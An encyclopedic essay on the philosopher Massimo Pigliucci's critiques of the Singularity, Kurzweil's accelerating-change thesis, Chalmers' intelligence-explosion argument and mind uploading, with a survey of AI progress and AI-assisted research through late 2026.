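# Massimo Pigliucci on the Singularity, mind uploading and AI risk

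## Who Massimo Pigliucci is and which ideas he disputes

Massimo Pigliucci (born 1964) is an Italian evolutionary biologist and philosopher of science who teaches at the City University of New York (CUNY). General readers know him mostly for his books on Stoicism and his long campaign against creationism and other pseudoscience. From 2009 he also criticized, in writing and talks, three ideas about the future of computing. The best known is the Singularity, a predicted time when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The others are that people will be able to move their minds into computers, and that advanced AI could wipe humanity out. The same people often hold all three ideas, but whether machines will become far more capable than people is a separate question from whether they could be conscious or whether they could be dangerous, and a person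 can say yes to any one of these and no to the others.

### Career

Pigliucci was born in Monrovia, Liberia, and grew up in Rome, where he took his first degree at Sapienza University in 1986. He earned a doctorate in genetics at the University of Ferrara in 1990 and a second doctorate at the University of Connecticut in 1994. The City College of New York's profile *Massimo Pigliucci* lists the second as evolutionary biology, while the Nour Foundation's *Massimo Pigliucci* lists it as botany. After postdoctoral research at Brown University, he worked at the University of Tennessee. He studied phenotypic plasticity, the ability of the same genes to produce different bodies in different environments, as when a plant grows tall in shade and squat in full sun. He won the Society for the Study of Evolution's Dobzhansky Prize for promising young researchers, in 1996 according to Neurotree's *Massimo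 Pigliucci, PhD* and in 1997 according to another account.

In 2003 he completed a third doctorate, in the philosophy of science, at Tennessee. According to an interview with Singularity Weblog, a midlife crisis led to the change of career. At Stony Brook University he belonged to both the department of ecology and evolution and the philosophy department. He then moved to CUNY as a philosopher, first at Lehman College, where he was working in January 2011, and later at City College, where he is now K.D. Irani Professor of Philosophy. The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected him a fellow for his research on genes and environment and for his "public defense of evolutionary biology from pseudo-scientific attack". As part of that defence, he publicly debated the creationists Duane Gish and Kent Hovind and the intelligent design proponent William Dembski.

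### How he approaches a claim

Years of arguing with creationists left Pigliucci with a professional interest in the demarcation problem, the problem of how to tell science from pseudoscience, and both from inquiry that is neither. He wrote a book on it, *Nonsense on Stilts* (2010), and edited a collection on it with the philosopher Maarten Boudry in 2013. In the book, he places the search for extraterrestrial intelligence outside both solid science and pseudoscience. A claim can also be philosophical, in which case what matters is whether its concepts are clear and its premises support its conclusion.

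He brought this habit to the Singularity. In the subtitle of his blog post *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Pigliucci (2011) asked whether Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the idea, was a visionary or a "pseudoscientific crank". In the same post he said he would answer the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, another defender of the idea, in academic publications. So he judged Kurzweil largely by scientific standards and Chalmers by philosophical ones.

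He also puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the new claim. When readers pressed him in the comments under the Kurzweil post, he answered that he had never called uploading a mind impossible in principle. He objected that transhumanists, who want to use technology to change the human condition fundamentally, had not done the work needed "to even begin to show that it is possible". This objection supports only the conclusion that uploading has not been shown to be possible, which is weaker than saying it is impossible, and new evidence could overturn it. But Pigliucci closed the same post with what he said might be a "knock down argument" against the Singularity, and he bears the burden of proof for that stronger claim.

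Another of his rules is to defer to experts. At a skeptics' conference in 2010, he argued that people outside a field are not qualified to reject a consensus within it, such as the one on climate change. This rule was little help with the Singularity because few academics had studied it, so Pigliucci had to weigh the arguments himself. Chalmers (2010) observed in *The Singularity* that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute.

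He is an atheist, and his doubts about uploading do not rest on a belief in souls. He draws his comparisons from biology, and in the 2011 comments he used photosynthesis and the chemistry of carbon and silicon.

### The blogs and the podcast

Most of what Pigliucci has published on these subjects appeared outside academic journals. His posts on Kurzweil and Chalmers appeared on *Rationally Speaking*, which began as a monthly internet column in August 2000, became a blog in August 2005 and carried his posts until March 2014. The Kurzweil post drew 127 comments, and his replies include some of his clearest statements of his own position. His academic contribution was a chapter on mind uploading in a 2014 collection. He also recorded a video debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who in 2009 founded LessWrong, a web forum on rationality.

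Pigliucci co-hosted the podcast of the same name with Julia Galef, a writer he had met at a skeptics' conference in September 2009. The first episode came out on 1 February 2010. Galef recalls on Rationally Speaking's *about the podcast* page that the New York City Skeptics sponsored the show and Benny Pollak produced it in his Greenwich Village studio. Pigliucci's last episode as co-host was number 132, recorded before an audience in April 2015. Galef continued alone until 2021.

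Most episodes had nothing to do with AI. The range ran from vegetarianism to string theory, and Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast* listing shows only an occasional return to the subject. These episodes come closest to it:

| Episode | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 September 2010 | Transhumanism: whether its goals are realistic, and whether they are desirable |
| 34 | 8 May 2011 | Celebrities who spread bad ideas, with Kurzweil among the examples |
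| 59 | 25 April 2012 | The argument that our world may be a computer simulation, with David Kyle Johnson |
| 95 | 27 October 2013 | The computational theory of mind and uploading, with Gerard O'Brien |
| 113 | 27 July 2014 | The Turing test, after reports that the program "Eugene Goostman" had passed it |

In the last of these, the hosts discussed the Turing test as a standard for consciousness. Alan Turing had proposed it in 1950 for a different purpose, to replace the question of whether machines can think. A machine passes if a human judge, exchanging typed messages with it, cannot tell it from a person. People on every side of this debate often slip from discussing intelligence to discussing consciousness.

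The two hosts approached such questions differently. Galef had studied statistics at Columbia University and worked as a freelance journalist. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques and had close ties to LessWrong, and she was its president until 2016, according to the EA Forum's *Julia Galef*. She was interested in how people can reason better and change their minds, and on one episode she described keeping a journal of things that surprised her. Pigliucci was interested in what counts as knowledge and, increasingly, in how to live. After he left, the programme changed, and Galef covered subjects familiar on LessWrong. Within five months, according to Play Podcasts' episode list, she had recorded episodes on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice, and on a theorem of Bayesian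 probability that seems to imply that rational people cannot disagree once they have shared what they know.

When the blog ended, Pigliucci started an online journal, *Scientia Salon*, in 2014. He followed it with the blog *Footnotes to Plato*, named after Alfred North Whitehead's remark that European philosophy is a series of footnotes to Plato. He now writes a Substack newsletter, *Figs in Winter*.

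### Two versions of the Singularity

The word "singularity" is older than the movement. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term in 1983, comparing the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, past which nobody can see. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005. By then people were using the word for several predictions, two of which matter most here.

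Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is based on accelerating change. He defines it as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expects it around 2045. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, according to which evolution inherently speeds up, first in living things and then in technology. He has in mind exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. For example, a quantity that doubles every year is about a billion times larger after thirty years, while one that gains one unit a year is 30 units larger.

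The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Its successors could do the same, leaving human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. For example, if a company's program became slightly better than the company's engineers at writing AI programs, it could write a better one, which could write a better one still, and the engineers would soon be unable to follow the work.

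Accelerating change is a claim about technology as a whole, based on a historical trend, while the intelligence explosion is a claim about a feedback loop that begins once a machine is good enough at designing machines. Technology could improve exponentially for a century without an explosion in Good's sense if people did all the designing. A single project could also start the loop during a decade when most other technology wasn't improving. Discrediting Kurzweil's trend lines would therefore not weaken Good's argument.

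Readers of the 2011 post made this point to Pigliucci, who replied that he did not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change. He was right in the sense that an explosion would cause very rapid change, but Good's argument does not require a long acceleration beforehand.

Part of the confusion comes from a third idea, the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Assume that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The total time is

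2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and on paper an unlimited number of doublings fits into it. The laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, as Chalmers notes, though perhaps far above human speed. He treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since a machine can become faster without becoming any cleverer, and he keeps the word "singularity" for Good's idea. For the purposes of that argument he also measures intelligence wholly by what a system does. A machine could then be far more intelligent than any person whether or not it had any experiences.

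### Minds, computers and existential risk

Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Suppose a hospital scans a dying woman's brain in enough detail to record every nerve cell and connection, and a computer runs a working model based on the scan. The program answers to her name, describes her wedding and asks after her children. Engineers would call the program an emulation, meaning a simulation accurate enough to behave roughly as the original does. Calling it an upload usually also implies that it is conscious and that it is the same woman rather than a new being with her memories. Even perfect behaviour would leave both questions open.

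People who hope for mind uploading usually draw on two theories from the philosophy of mind. One is the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of computation. In the theory's classical form, this means manipulating symbols according to rules. A child who adds 27 and 15 on paper writes down the 2, carries the 1 and gets 42 by following rules for manipulating written marks, much as a pocket calculator manipulates electrical signals. On the classical theory, recognising a face or deciding to take an umbrella is the same sort of process, but far more complicated and hidden from view.

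Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature wince, protect the injured part and want the feeling to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it has a nervous system like ours, one like an octopus's or none at all. Functionalism does not require the role to be a computation, so a person can accept it and reject the computational theory. But it lends support to substrate independence, the claim that a mind could run on any material that supports the right organisation, just as a chess game stays the same when the players move it from a wooden board to a screen. Pigliucci wrote in 2011 that he was suspicious of this claim, which he called "substrate neutrality".

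An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The standard example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. An earthquake that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would survive and recover. Yudkowsky considers advanced AI an existential risk, and Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion, alongside cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty. A risk is existential because of how much would be lost, however unlikely the loss, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction qualifies.

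## Whether machine intelligence will run away from us

Pigliucci criticized the two versions of the Singularity separately. In November 2009 he wrote about a talk in which Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion, and in April 2011 he wrote about Kurzweil and accelerating change. His case against Kurzweil is stronger, partly because much of it concerns evolution, his original field.

### The objections to Kurzweil

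Pigliucci worked from a single essay, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He first recalled Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and write images directly onto the retina. He then objected to Kurzweil's definition of a Singularity as a period when rapid technological change permanently transforms human life. By that definition, several have happened already, and farming and the steam engine would seem to qualify. The complaint about the wording is fair, but Kurzweil's forecast is more specific than his definition. He also expected human-level AI by 2030, and no earlier technology brought anything like that.

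Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with the same built-in acceleration. Pigliucci replied that the word "evolution" covers unrelated processes: the cosmos merely changes over time, living things evolve without anyone planning the result, and technology needs designers. A law that held for one of these would not be evidence about the others. He also denied that biological evolution has sped up in any scientifically sensible way over billions of years, or that exponential growth is a feature of it. Without the biology, Kurzweil can extrapolate only from the history of technology, which is a far shorter record.

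Pigliucci also criticized the essay's charts. One plotted no data, according to Pigliucci, and the others lined up hand-picked milestones, such as the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art, on the way to the transistor. Picking milestones by hand can create the appearance of acceleration where there is none. People know the recent past in far more detail than the distant past, so a list of great events will usually have several from the last century and only a handful from each of the first few billion years. A writer in 1900 could have drawn the same kind of curve, ending with the railway and the telegraph, and concluded that the climax was due around then.

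Kurzweil also claimed that technological change as a whole is exponential. Pigliucci doubted that anyone could measure it on one consistent scale. Engineers can plot the speed of processors, but that is one technology among many, and airliners in 2011 flew no faster than those of the 1960s. This may be his best objection, and it still holds. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* now combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale, but it only compares those models with one another and doesn't measure technology in general.

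Pigliucci also complained that Kurzweil treats history as having a purpose. In Kurzweil's account, six epochs lead from physics and chemistry to a universe that "wakes up", much as the medieval great chain of being led from minerals through plants, animals and people to God. The resemblance helps explain why critics call the movement a secular religion, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

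### The Pigliucci paradox

Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe. Pigliucci asked why this has not already happened, and called the puzzle the "Pigliucci paradox".

He modelled it on the Fermi paradox. Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi listened to colleagues explain that the galaxy was probably full of intelligent life, and asked where it was. The question is awkward because of the arithmetic. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation spreading at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in

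100,000 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000,000 years,

which is less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Even at a tenth of that speed, the crossing would take less than a hundredth of it. Nothing obliges the first Singularity to begin on Earth. If Singularities are a normal outcome of evolution, one should have begun elsewhere long ago, and its machines should have arrived.

This is a good argument against Kurzweil's cosmic forecast, but a much weaker one against the idea that people will build superhuman AI on Earth. A machine could outthink every human being and never leave the solar system, and a thousand such machines around distant stars might leave no trace that astronomers would have noticed. To rule them out, Pigliucci would need to add the premise that superhuman intelligence almost always expands into space. This premise has some support, because one expanding civilisation would be enough to fill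 the galaxy, however many others did not expand.

But perhaps there were no other civilisations. Suppose that the galaxy has 100 billion stars, and that each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a technological civilisation. The expected number is then 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.1, and the chance that we have no neighbours is about 90%. We would still find ourselves on a planet where a civilisation had arisen, because the other planets would have nobody to ask the question. Kurzweil concluded in a later chapter of the same book that humanity is probably alone. Pigliucci allowed that Fermi's argument is not conclusive. His own isn't either, because it depends just as much on the existence of other civilisations.

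The reply also weakens a common argument for the Singularity, that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, its appearance on Earth is poor evidence that anyone can make it again. Chalmers, answering 26 commentaries on his paper, took the point seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. A believer could still say that the luck came earlier, at the origin of life, and that the path from simple animals to people was comparatively easy.

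### Chalmers' argument and the complaints of 2009

Chalmers gave his talk at CUNY's Graduate Center, and Pigliucci's scathing account of it appeared the next day. In the paper that followed in 2010, Chalmers set out the argument in steps:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will soon be AI++.
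4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades.

Pigliucci's first complaint was that Chalmers never defined these terms. Chalmers may not have defined them in person, but his paper does, though only by way of "intelligence", which Pigliucci considered hard to explain and harder to measure. The paper also restates the argument without that word, using any ability G that helps its owner build systems with still more of G, and any ability H that we care about and that rises when G rises. For example, G could be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If programs can write programs that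 are better at programming, and those programs also reason better, both abilities will grow rapidly. Chalmers leaves open the factual question of whether skill at programming does bring other abilities with it. Pigliucci's doubt about measuring intelligence still partly stands.

Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof by stating premises and leaving the audience to find fault with them. In the paper, Chalmers argues for each premise. For the first, he appeals to evolution and to brain emulation. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. For the second, he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children is not an extendible method, and neither is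 emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is one, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. These arguments may be wrong, but they are the kind of positive reasons Pigliucci had asked for.

Pigliucci thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false. In Chalmers's paper, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers sorts defeaters into unfavourable situations, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and missing or contrary motives, as when people decide to ban the research. The argument could therefore be wrong even if there were no defeaters. If clever machines turned out to be no better than people at designing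 machines, premise 3 would be false because the machines would lack the ability it assumes.

One of Chalmers' own footnotes gives the objection a little support. He admits that the line between having an ability that circumstances block and lacking the ability is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. A defender of his argument could therefore excuse a failure caused by a lack of electricity or chips as a mere defeater. His conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it is only that superintelligence will arrive if nothing gets in the way.

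Pigliucci's complaint about extrapolation was his most mistaken. He reported that Chalmers had extrapolated from the growth of computing power to an explosion of intelligence. When Pigliucci raised this in the discussion, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but Pigliucci's colleagues told him that Chalmers had used it several times. The philosopher Richard Brown, who had also heard the talk, wrote in *The Singularity, Again*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains, that he couldn't remember whether Chalmers had used the word but was sure that the argument did not depend on it. Brown wrote that the argument rested on evolution and on extendible methods.

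The paper supports Brown. Chalmers calls hardware trends a poor guide and names software as the biggest bottleneck, which is close to what Pigliucci believed. Chalmers does use a milder kind of extrapolation in his case for premise 2, where he observes that computer products soon become obsolete and expects the same of human-level AI.

None of the four complaints touches the premise on which the argument most depends. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one that built it. After n generations the level is 1.1ⁿ times the human one, and 49 generations are enough to pass a hundred times human ability. Now suppose that the gains halve, so that the first is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. Then

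1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

and the machines never get more than about 21% beyond us, however many generations they go through. With the first pattern there is an explosion, and with the second there is a modest improvement that levels off.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He doubts them mainly because small differences between human designers seem to have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing's abilities were not so far above the average person's, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's to nothing comparable. One famous case is weak evidence for a general law, particularly as Turing also had training and colleagues that most people lack. The philosopher Ned Block raised a related doubt at the seminar Brown described. Human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks", and separate tricks may not multiply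 as a single ability would. In his later reply, Chalmers said that his argument's success may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

### AI progress since 2009

In the same 2009 post, Pigliucci wrote that AI research had made little progress after decades of attempts. He suggested that this may be because human intelligence is not algorithmic, at least not in the way that computer programs are. Chalmers also acknowledged that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

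The claim about progress is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Hardly anyone expected this so soon, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

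When a reader challenged Pigliucci in 2009, he said that the chess computer Deep Blue was not more intelligent than Garry Kasparov, only better at chess, which is a highly computable activity. He could say the same of mathematics. Williams also raises the possibility that this sort of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model might prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and carries out research. Claude runs algorithms, whether or not brains do, so algorithms can do intellectual work that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years. This is strong evidence against Pigliucci's explanation for the slow progress, at least in the behavioural sense of intelligence that Chalmers uses. It does not show whether Claude understands anything or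 is conscious.

### Speed, software and computing power

Another point Pigliucci made in 2009 has lasted better. Computers already calculated far faster than people but were still nowhere near intelligent, so he concluded that a lack of computing power or speed was not the problem.

Recent figures from Anthropic support part of this. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before it is trained to solve problems and assist people. According to 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan holds that better algorithms have been the main source of the growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art,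 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

OpenAI's models show how much training after pretraining can improve a model. GPT-4o and its successor o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and GPT-4o scored 127. Better data also helps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

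Yet in 2009 the field lacked enough computing power as well as the right software. The fastest supercomputer in November 2009, Jaguar in Tennessee, performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Kaplan's figure, would have taken Jaguar nearly 180 years. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, generating training data and the later stage of training.

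Computing power and better algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little or not at all in small training runs but help a lot in large ones. A researcher with a small computer might test such an algorithm and discard it. So Pigliucci was right that speed alone would not produce intelligence, but wrong to conclude that a lack of computing power was not holding the field back.

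### Whether the feedback loop has begun

An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires machines to take over the work of designing better machines, so rapid progress alone is not yet one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. The company proposed that laboratories publish the share of their AI research and development that AI performs, and gave a snapshot of its own position. Anthropic was measuring itself, though it planned to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

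AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to METR, an independent group that tests AI models. METR warned in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

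How much of the speed-up comes from AI is in dispute. METR's estimate was 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, on the grounds that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

On this formula, a laboratory that doubled both its labour and its computing power would double its pace. If it could not add computing power, it would need about 3.5 times as much labour to do the same. This matters for Good's argument because a program can add labour by copying itself in minutes, but adding computing power requires somebody to build data centres. An intelligence explosion could still happen, though more slowly than the picture of a machine rewriting its own code suggests.

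Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that it was only catching up on a one-off gain. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic was only catching up, its acceleration is no sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Another doubling at a company that had already had its gain from reasoning would be evidence against this explanation.

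The capability scores also can't show whether the proportionality thesis is true. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Whether those steps are proportionate gains in intelligence depends on how much intelligence a point represents, and Chalmers conceded that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

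Chalmers thought that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to continue. People have started to make that choice in a small way. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model for at least six weeks to work on security and on keeping its models' behaviour in line with human intentions.

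## Whether a mind could be uploaded to a computer

In *Mind uploading* (2014), Pigliucci replied to a chapter by Chalmers in the same book, *Intelligence Unbound*. The editors, Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick, had invited him as what he called the "token skeptic". He worked out much of his reply in blog posts in the summer of 2013. The two philosophers disagree about whether an upload would have experiences and whether it would be the same person who was scanned.

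### Chalmers' case for conscious uploads

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three procedures. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny robot attaches to each neuron, learns to imitate it and replaces it, until no neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner fine enough to record a living brain at work without harming it, and Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon.

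Nobody knows why brain processes produce experience, and no instrument detects experience. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, and Chalmers leans towards this view. He admits that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

His main argument uses the gradual procedure. Suppose each artificial part does exactly what the neuron it replaced did. The patient then talks and behaves as before, and still says she is conscious. Her experience must vanish suddenly, fade away or stay.

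If her experience vanished suddenly, a single replacement would have ended it. The surgeons could divide that replacement into smaller and smaller ones, until replacing a tiny part of a cell made the difference between a full mental life and none. If her experience faded gradually, she might at some stage see only in black and white while describing the red of a tomato and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a mind in good working order could be so wrong about itself. He concludes that her experience would remain, and that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects in a system, whatever the system is made of.

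John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, reviewed both chapters for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies. He suspected that the step about fading assumes what it should prove. A biological theorist would expect experience to fade in this way while speech and behaviour continued. Danaher also objected that Chalmers simply assumes perfect replacement parts. Chalmers openly acknowledges this assumption, and most of his dispute with Pigliucci is about whether it is justified.

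### The Chinese room

In *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories*, Pigliucci (2013) attacked the computational theory of mind with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the ones it lists as a reply and passes them back. To the people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the man is only matching shapes. A digital computer also works by applying rules to symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Pigliucci thought that Searle "got it essentially right".

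Pigliucci limited this conclusion in a later post, *Three and a half thought experiments in philosophy of mind* (2013). The argument does not show that thinking has nothing to do with computing, or that computers cannot behave intelligently. By "understanding" he meant awareness of what one is doing. For example, a pocket calculator can find a square root without knowing what a square root is.

A reader who signed himself Disagreeable Me gave what philosophers call the virtual minds reply. The man is only one part of the system, and the understanding could belong to a second mind that the whole process supports, much as one computer can run another as a program. Searle's response to such objections was that the man could memorise the book and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know Chinese. The reader answered that the man's brain would then support two minds, only one of which spoke Chinese.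 This sounds far-fetched, but so does memorising a rule book of that size. Another commenter observed that no single brain cell understands Chinese either. These replies show that the man's ignorance of Chinese can't rule out a second mind in the room, though they don't prove that there is one.

In the July post, Pigliucci also cited the record of AI since 1980 as evidence for Searle, noting that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson had trouble with questions that required a feel for human culture. Language models have since made that evidence out of date. But by his own later account it was never relevant, because Searle's argument is about consciousness and not about what machines can do. Pigliucci expected a computer to pass the Turing test eventually, and said this would show only that it could simulate a person's outward behaviour.

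### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

Pigliucci believed that uploading depends on the computational theory of mind, so he looked for further weaknesses in it and found one in the work of Jerry Fodor, a founder of the theory who later complained that others had applied it too broadly. Fodor distinguished modular mental processes, which work in isolation, from global ones, which can draw on anything a person knows. Some optical illusions are modular, so two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A detective deciding whether to believe an alibi is thinking globally. According to Fodor, only modular processes are computational in a strong sense, and Pigliucci counted consciousness among the global ones.

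Danaher called this little more than an appeal to authority, because Pigliucci gave none of Fodor's reasons and did not mention that the psychologist Steven Pinker had answered them.

Pigliucci's objection from the Church-Turing thesis is more careful. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. Alan Turing's thesis, which is equivalent to one by the logician Alonzo Church, is that such a machine can do any calculation that a person could do by rote. Some philosophers have taken it to mean that a computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. In an August 2013 post, Pigliucci drew on the Turing scholar Jack Copeland to show that the thesis does not mean this. He quoted versions of the mistake by Daniel Dennett and by Paul and Patricia Churchland, and marked each one "NOT TRUE".

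Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. If a physical process depended on the answers to a problem like this, no ordinary computer could simulate the process exactly. The Church-Turing thesis is about rote calculation, so it leaves open whether nature contains such processes and whether the brain is one of them.

This is correct, and it means computationalists can't rely on something they had treated as a proof, but it isn't evidence that the brain does anything uncomputable. Readers replied that all known laws of physics can be simulated to any desired precision, and that the designs for machines more powerful than Turing's require the impossible, such as finishing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Pigliucci conceded that Copeland treats the matter as an open question.

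He also rejected the argument that the brain must be a computer because everything is. In the most extreme version of that idea, a bucket of water performs every possible computation, given a suitable description of its molecules. We would then learn nothing about brains by saying that they compute. This is a good objection, but it applies only to computationalists who think that everything computes, and many hold that brains carry out particular computations that buckets do not.

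Chalmers' case also does not require the computational theory of mind to be true. It requires only that a computer can simulate what neurons do, just as a computer can simulate a hurricane even though the hurricane is not computing anything. Even if Fodor is right that much of thinking is not computation, a simulation of every neuron might still reproduce it. Chalmers acknowledges in his chapter that an uncomputable process in the neurons would be a real obstacle.

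Someone can also accept part of the computational theory of mind and reject uploading. The philosopher Gerard O'Brien, the guest on Rationally Speaking's *The computational theory of mind* (2013), was sympathetic to a limited version of the theory. According to Pigliucci, O'Brien disappointed Julia Galef by saying that uploading would not happen, at least not in the way Kurzweil expects.

### Sugar, calculators and silicon

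Pigliucci argued that a computer model of a brain might produce no consciousness, just as a model of photosynthesis makes no sugar, however accurate it is. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but he adds that a simulated computer is a computer. The calculator on a phone is only a program, yet it does real arithmetic. The question is whether consciousness is more like sugar, which a simulation can't make, or more like arithmetic, which a simulation can do.

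SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* suggests that a brain's product is movement. A simulation connected to a robot arm can pick up a real cup. This is true of the brain's control of a body, which does resemble arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that experience comes with that control. Pigliucci's analogy doesn't settle the matter either, because it gives no reason to group consciousness with sugar. Chalmers does have a reason to group it with arithmetic, the gradual replacement argument, but it works only if perfect replacement parts can exist.

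Pigliucci's objection from chemistry concerns the material that artificial neurons would be made of. Life on Earth is based on carbon, and he thought silicon was the only other element that could form molecules of similar complexity. Neurons have to grow, form connections, and release and respond to chemical signals, so "not just any chemical will do". He wrote that it is an empirical question, which nobody has answered, whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones.

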